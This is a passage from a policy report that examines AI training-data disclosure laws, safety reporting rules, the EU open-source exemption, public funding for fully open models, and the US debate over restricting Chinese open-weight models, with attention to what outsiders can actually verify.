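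xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that compulsory disclosure destroys trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and forces companies to speak, in breach of the First. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case was pending. xAI also argued that the information would help competitors more than consumers. Shen and colleagues agree that the law doesn't explain how consumers would benefit, but they conclude that it should require more useful information, while xAI wants it struck down.

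xAI's claim about trade secrets looks weaker beside what it has done in Europe, where it had published a training data summary for Grok by August 2026. Either that summary reveals no valuable secrets, or xAI was willing to reveal them to sell its model in the EU. Since the AI Accountability Lab gave the Grok 4.5 summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, the first explanation seems more likely.

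### Safety tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers claims about safety rather than training data. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

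The law makes companies' statements easier to enforce in two ways. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer that breaks its own published plan can be fined up to $1 million. It also requires a company that removes trade secrets or security details from a published document to give its reasons and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

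SB 53 does not enable outsiders to repeat a developer's tests. To verify a report that a model gave no useful help with making a pathogen, for example, an outsider would need the model, with its safeguards in the same state, and the full evaluation setup. The law requires only a summary. Some of the missing material would be dangerous to publish, but the law does not require a company to show it to an independent evaluator either. Each company also writes its own plan, so the threat of a fine for breaking it encourages cautious promises.

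New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these companies.

The federal government has tried to limit such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed freeze on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. xAI argues, among other things, that AB 2013 does this. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national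 disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation.

### An author looks for her book

The EU summary is supposed to help copyright holders, such as a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book.

The developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion. A pirated collection of 200,000 books, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to 20 billion tokens, or 0.2%. The developer could cover it with a general description, such as "fiction and non-fiction text in English", without naming it.

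The developer could also have obtained her book in another way. If it scraped the book from a pirate website, the summary should name the site only if it is among the top 10% of domains. If the developer bought and scanned printed copies, a short description of "other sources" is enough. If her publisher licensed the book, the summary shows only that the developer has licences for text, so she would do better to ask the publisher.

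California's law helps her even less. A book is under copyright from the moment its author writes it, so a model trained on many recent books must have been trained on copyrighted material. Google states that its datasets "may include" such material, but she can't tell from this whether they include her novel.

If a summary names a dataset and its version, and the dataset is public, a writer can search it for a distinctive sentence from her book. This is the best check the current rules offer her, and it is possible only because the data is open. Finding the book would not prove that the developer used it, because developers usually filter a dataset before training. Not finding it would rule out only that dataset as a source.

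A copyright holder could complain to the AI Office, but the office does not check individual works. The remaining option is to go to court, where it helps to have evidence already. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He therefore advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible. His opinion does not bind the Court, but it shows that a publisher needs evidence of training to get such questions heard, and the developer holds that evidence. A list of the domains Google scraped might have supplied some of it.

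Some American authors have learned more about the use of their books through court cases than through disclosure laws. A court order let rights holders inspect OpenAI's training data, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books came with a list that authors could search by title. The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, not necessarily which ones it trained on, but it lets an author check for a particular book, which no disclosure law does. For authors, the AI Act and AB 2013 both have a specification gap, because neither requires membership access.

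### The lesson of food labels

Supporters of disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues argue that American food labels are a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, later gave up checking by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. (Injunctions are one of its stronger tools, so this understates its activity, but hundreds of thousands of label claims were on the market.)

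A false food label is easier to catch than a false summary of training data, because any laboratory can buy the food and measure its vitamins, but nobody can measure what data went into a finished AI model. Food companies also have an incentive to catch their competitors. POM Wonderful, which makes pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that it said was misleadingly sold as pomegranate juice. Shen and colleagues add that food agencies employ many expert scientists, whereas governments have few AI experts.

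Labels can also have unintended effects. When American law began to require warnings about sesame, some manufacturers added it to their products because listing it was safer than guaranteeing that none had got in by accident. AI developers could similarly state that their data may contain copyrighted and personal material, whether or not they have tried to remove it. Google's statement, which comes close to this, protects the company from a charge of concealment and gives it no reason to change its data.

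Consumers can't put much pressure on developers either. Few will read a training data summary, and those who do may have no better alternative if every good model was trained on similar web data. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else.

Food labels have also had successes, such as when many manufacturers removed trans fats from their recipes after American labels had to show them from 2006. But trans fats were a single ingredient with a known harm and available substitutes, and the label gave an amount that anyone could compare. A training data summary has none of these advantages. So far, there is no good evidence that either the EU summaries or AB 2013 has changed which data developers use.

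### Arguments for the present rules

Defenders of these laws can reply that the laws are a first step, and the EU's experience partly supports this view. In January 2026 six of the most prominent developers had published no summary, and by December all of them had. The Commission can revise its form, and in September it opened a consultation that covers the use of copyrighted material in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab has also turned 80 scattered documents into a table of grades, which is the kind of work that Shen and colleagues recommend. But even if developers earned better grades on the present form, an author still could not tell from it whether they had used her book, so the form itself has to change.

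Even a brief statement gives regulators and litigants something to hold a company to, if it is specific. If a developer says that it used no data from its users, one internal email could prove it wrong, and a whistleblower would know what to report. The AI Office has opened a channel for such reports, and SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious safety risks. A statement that the training data "may include" user data is of little use here, because no document could contradict it. Regulators could fix much of this problem without a new law by rejecting summaries that use such wording where the form asks for a yes or no.

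Companies object that fuller disclosure would expose trade secrets. At a debate in Brussels in November 2024, Ania Helseth of Meta defended the need to protect them, according to Open Future. Abbas Lightwalla, who represents the recorded music industry, answered that disclosure must be possible because many developers already disclose their training data. Their example shows that disclosure is feasible, but not that it would be harmless to a commercial company, since the developers who disclose most are often public or non-profit projects with fewer competitors.

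The trade secrets argument is strongest for the exact mixture of sources and the methods of filtering them, but the EU form already lets developers keep both secret. The argument is much weaker for a single book, because telling the novelist whether it was in the training data reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. Somebody who could ask about millions of books might reconstruct part of the dataset, but a law could prevent that by letting people ask only about works they own. The developer would still have to pay for a search system and face lawsuits from authors who learned that their books were used.

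## Exemptions, funding, purchasing rules and labels that reward openness

Disclosure laws have so far produced many short summaries but little that outsiders can check. Governments and other bodies also try to encourage openness by offering lighter regulation, funding, contracts or labels to developers who release their work. How much this helps verification depends on what developers must publish to qualify.

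### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act frees developers of open-source general-purpose models from three duties that developers of closed models have.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
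| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public training data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety tests and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

The exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of a model's training calculations is six times its number of weights times its number of training tokens. For the larger version of the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly 60% of the limit. The exemption therefore matters most for small and medium-sized models.

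To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires the largest users to ask for separate permission. The developer also must not make money from the model, even indirectly, such as by demanding users' personal data in return for access.

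These rules exclude some well-known models that their developers call open. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences for Chinese open-weight models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would also disqualify a developer from the exemption.

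But the guidelines set strict conditions for the licence while requiring little of the release's contents. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) objected, when the Act was nearly final, that its definition of an open-source model leaves out training data. The Act's preamble nevertheless describes models that meet the definition as having "high levels of transparency and openness". Open Future thought legislators had trusted developers to follow community norms about data. It argued that no such norms existed, because Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral had all been released with barely any information about their training data.

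Suppose one company publishes its weights under a free licence, with a few pages about the architecture and how to use the model. A second company also publishes its training data, code and checkpoints. Both get the same exemption, but the second has given authors grounds to sue and shown competitors its data mixture. A third company, which publishes nothing, has to keep technical documentation on its data for the AI Office. The first company doesn't, so the regulator may end up with less information about the data behind an "open" model than about the data behind a closed one. (The Office can still question the first company about its copyright policy and its summary.)

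The exemption has a good purpose, since a university team may be unable to afford the paperwork. If the EU demanded full training data, some developers would probably keep their weights private as well, and outsiders couldn't test those models freely. A better condition would be for developers to publish the technical documentation that the exemption now lets them skip. This would add little work for a fully open developer, since most of the information is already in its release, and it would give the public at least a specific account to check against other evidence.

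### Public money for fully open models

Exemptions reduce a developer's paperwork but don't pay for chips. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-source AI can't serve the public without public money for data, computing and the cost of running models after release. They also argue that outsiders can't verify safety claims without the training data and the methods used after pre-training. This is too strong for claims about behaviour, since CAISI could use the weights alone to test whether GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests. But the argument does hold for claims about the training data, such as "We removed instructions for making pathogens from the training data". Several authors work for organisations that build or promote publicly funded AI, including LAION, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

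In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), NVIDIA's share was $77 million, which leaves $75 million from the foundation. The money has paid for a computing cluster that began operating in May 2026. Research under the award has produced Molmo 2, a family of models that interpret images and video, along with nine datasets under a permissive licence.

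The award could also help outsiders learn about models that the developer trained and rejected, which replaying a training run doesn't show. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. If Ai2 publishes those experiments too, outsiders can see what it tried before choosing the version it released.

According to the Apertus technical report, the Swiss consortium released checkpoints, evaluation suites, training code and data preparation scripts. Anyone can use these scripts to rebuild the training corpus from public datasets, unless the datasets' owners have changed or withdrawn them.

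IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models called K2 Horizon in September 2026. Its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release includes the weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). The smallest model is for devices such as smartwatches, and the largest has 375 billion weights. The release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI. Xing also wanted to show regulators that an open model can compete with closed ones.

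| | Ai2's Olmo 3 | Apertus | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the largest model | 32 billion | 70 billion | 375 billion |
| Training data | Published, with a tool for searching it | Scripts that rebuild it from public datasets | Published, according to Xing |
| Training code and checkpoints | Published | Published | Published, according to Xing |
| Evaluation materials | Published | Published | Not among the items Xing listed |

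Olmo has the best record for verification, because outsiders have used its data to find errors, including the copied logic puzzles. K2 Horizon could become more useful, since Olmo 3 is much smaller than the models most people use, and a finding about a small model may not apply to a large one. But that depends on whether K2 Horizon's published data is complete, and so far the evidence for this is the founder's description. Auditors can replay OPEN-1B's training bit for bit, but published data and checkpoints alone don't make that possible for Olmo or K2 Horizon.

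Public money can also be divided among too many projects. Tan and colleagues describe European models for particular languages, including Finnish, Swedish and Italian, that developers trained mostly with public resources. The models worked for those languages, but splitting the computing time left no project with enough to build a leading model. European funders are now putting more into models that cover many languages.

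Private funders may also leave when their interests change. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) points out that NVIDIA benefits when more organisations run open-weight models, because they need chips to do it. This gives NVIDIA a reason to fund models that people can download, but not necessarily the slow work of documenting data. A public funder can require that documentation in the grant agreement. It could also require the grantee to publish the data, code and checkpoints, and set aside some computing time for outsiders who want to repeat parts of the training.

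### Public data and public contracts

Governments also hold data that developers can use. Works of the US federal government are free of copyright in the United States, and EU rules require public bodies to offer certain valuable datasets, such as weather records and maps, for free in machine-readable form. Developers may republish such open data, which removes one of the main obstacles to publishing a training corpus. The Common Pile, an 8-terabyte corpus that the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, much of it from governments and courts. Its makers trained models with 7 billion weights on it that did about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, both from 2023.

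Making data public doesn't oblige anyone to say whether they used it. A company can mix a public archive of court judgments with scraped novels without publishing either. Public datasets also change as agencies correct them, so an agency that wants to support verification should keep every old version and publish a hash of each. Developers can then name the exact version they used, and checkers can confirm that they are searching the same one.

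Many companies, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which calls for governments to invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks. A common evaluation framework would make scores easier to repeat if whoever runs it publishes the testing software. The letter does not call for the companies to publish their own training data.

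A government has more influence as a customer, since it can refuse to buy a system it can't inspect. In 2020 Amsterdam drew up standard contract terms that require suppliers of algorithmic systems to give the city the technical information it needs for an audit, though suppliers can keep their trade secrets from the public. The US federal government requires less. Under a July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in language models, suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing a system prompt, test results or other documentation. The order directs officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. Officials can compare these documents with the product's behavior, but they can't examine how that behavior came about.

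Contracts could also remove some obstacles for other testers. Tan and colleagues note that researchers often cannot tell which version of a model they are testing or whether it matches the one customers use, and that companies' terms of service can limit independent evaluation. A large public buyer could require fixed version names, notice before any change, and terms that allow anyone to test the product, none of which would reveal trade secrets. A right to audit, by contrast, belongs to the buyer, so the public learns from it only if the buyer publishes its findings.

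### The Digital Public Goods Standard

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which governments and UNICEF founded in 2019, gives its label to open products that meet nine criteria, including an open licence, clear ownership, documentation, respect for privacy law and a design that avoids harm. The label shows governments and development banks that they can reuse a product. At the beginning of 2026, the alliance's registry held 241 products, mostly software.

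AI systems have their own category, but in late 2025 it contained only a few applications under tentative review, held up by questions about open training data and evidence that the systems do no harm. An expert group convened by the alliance and UNICEF had recommended a pass-or-fail test based on the Open Source AI Definition, which accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself. The group also wanted developers to publish as much of the data as possible. Under this test more systems could earn the label, but a government that relied on it might not be able to find out what data a system was trained on.

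The group also recommended that applicants supply a risk assessment, a guide to responsible use and evidence of tests for bias and security. Stinckwich and colleagues observe that the group preferred public verification to self-declaration in its earlier discussion paper, but that its recommendations include no way to check the evidence independently. In their view, this leaves the credibility of self-reporting unresolved.

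In their July 2026 assessment, Stinckwich and colleagues recommend describing each system with the Model Openness Framework instead of treating openness as a yes-or-no question. This would help a buyer more than the present label does, because the buyer could see at once whether the data and evaluation code are available. They also recommend that funders and public buyers ask for regular reports after a system earns the label, since a developer can alter the system later. Finally, they recommend helping developing countries build their own capacity for testing and audits.

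Only 37 people answered the assessment's survey. The Asian Development Bank, which commissioned the assessment, belongs to the alliance and plans to submit its own systems for the label, so it has a reason to want criteria that AI systems can meet. Still, a label that no AI system can earn gives developers no reason to release anything. For a medical system with private data, the alliance could accept a published hash-tree root and an independent auditor's report in place of open data. This exception would not cover applicants that merely prefer to keep their data secret.

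### Washington's debate over restricting open weights

In July 2026 the US government considered restricting some of the most widely used open-weight models because Chinese companies had made them. This followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. The government had considered similar measures in 2025, but Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all of them.

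| Proposal | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List | Effectively cut off US access without a licence | Considered in 2025 and 2026; no listing over open-weight models by mid-October 2026 |
| Executive order on hosting | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Dropped in 2025 |
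| Ban on cloud companies doing business with the developers | Make the models much harder to rent in the US | Considered in July 2026, not adopted |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using or buying the models, or software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies and others, and models derived from them | Not yet law in mid-October 2026 |

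Supporters of restrictions had several concerns, only some of them about openness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes his post). In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared the models to Huawei network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio mast, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

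The companies that signed the July letter accepted that nobody can recall weights after release, but they opposed a ban. They argued that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The first argument is consistent with the tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which outsiders could run without asking Z.ai. But the safeguards may still fail, because anyone can remove them from their own copy of a model.

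Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that objection in a company statement. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a virus may spread long before anyone can produce a vaccine. But he opposed a ban on open weights, because criminals and foreign armies would ignore a rule for American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposed allowing any model that passes such tests onto the US market.

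Nearly everyone in this debate had money at stake. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models closed and were planning to go public, pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised the opposition, though OpenAI also signed the letter. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei's denial is compatible with part of the Times report, because he could want tougher treatment of Chinese companies without wanting to ban open weights.

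After the industry protested, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In August it settled on a plan for the government to examine advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. The plan is voluntary even for closed models, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House does not intend to publish it. So the exemption gives developers little reason to open a model. Unlike the EU's exemption, it also covers even the most capable models, which are the most useful to test before anyone can download their weights.

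Congress is still working on narrower measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The purchasing bans in the table would go further, and Zhou expects they could also discourage government contractors from using Chinese models in their other work.

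Such bans depend on a model's origin, which can be hard to verify. Section 1651 covers models made by fine-tuning, merging or distilling a banned one. An inspector who has the weights of both models can often recognise a fine-tuned copy, because most of its weights will still be close to the original's. A distilled model has its own weights, so the inspector would need the training data or reliable records of the model's origin. A contractor could keep both secret, and the Defense Department would have to rely on the contractor's word unless the contract gave inspectors access.

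The bans would also affect who can test these models. The China FIREWALL Act makes an exception for security research, but a ban on cloud companies would have affected researchers who can't afford to run a model of Kimi K3's size on their own machines. Attackers could still have downloaded the weights from the internet, while fewer American researchers could have checked what the models do.

| Instrument | Artifacts it yields | What outsiders can check as a result |
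|---|---|---|
| EU open-source exemption | Weights, with brief information on architecture and use | Behaviour |
| Funding for fully open models | Weights, code, checkpoints, and training data or scripts that rebuild it | Behaviour, data content, contamination and parts of the training process |
| Open government data | Datasets that developers may republish | Nothing about a model unless its developer publishes the whole corpus |
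| Contracts that require documentation or audits | Documents and test access, usually for the buyer alone | Only what the buyer publishes |
| Digital Public Goods Standard | Openly licensed components, documentation and, under the experts' proposal, as much data as possible | Potentially behaviour and some data claims, once AI systems qualify |
| US exemption from voluntary vetting | Nothing beyond what developers already release | Behaviour, after release |
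| Purchasing bans on Chinese models | None, though suppliers may keep better records of a model's origin | Nothing, unless those records become public |
| Ban on cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers (not adopted) | None, and fewer places to run published weights | Less than before |
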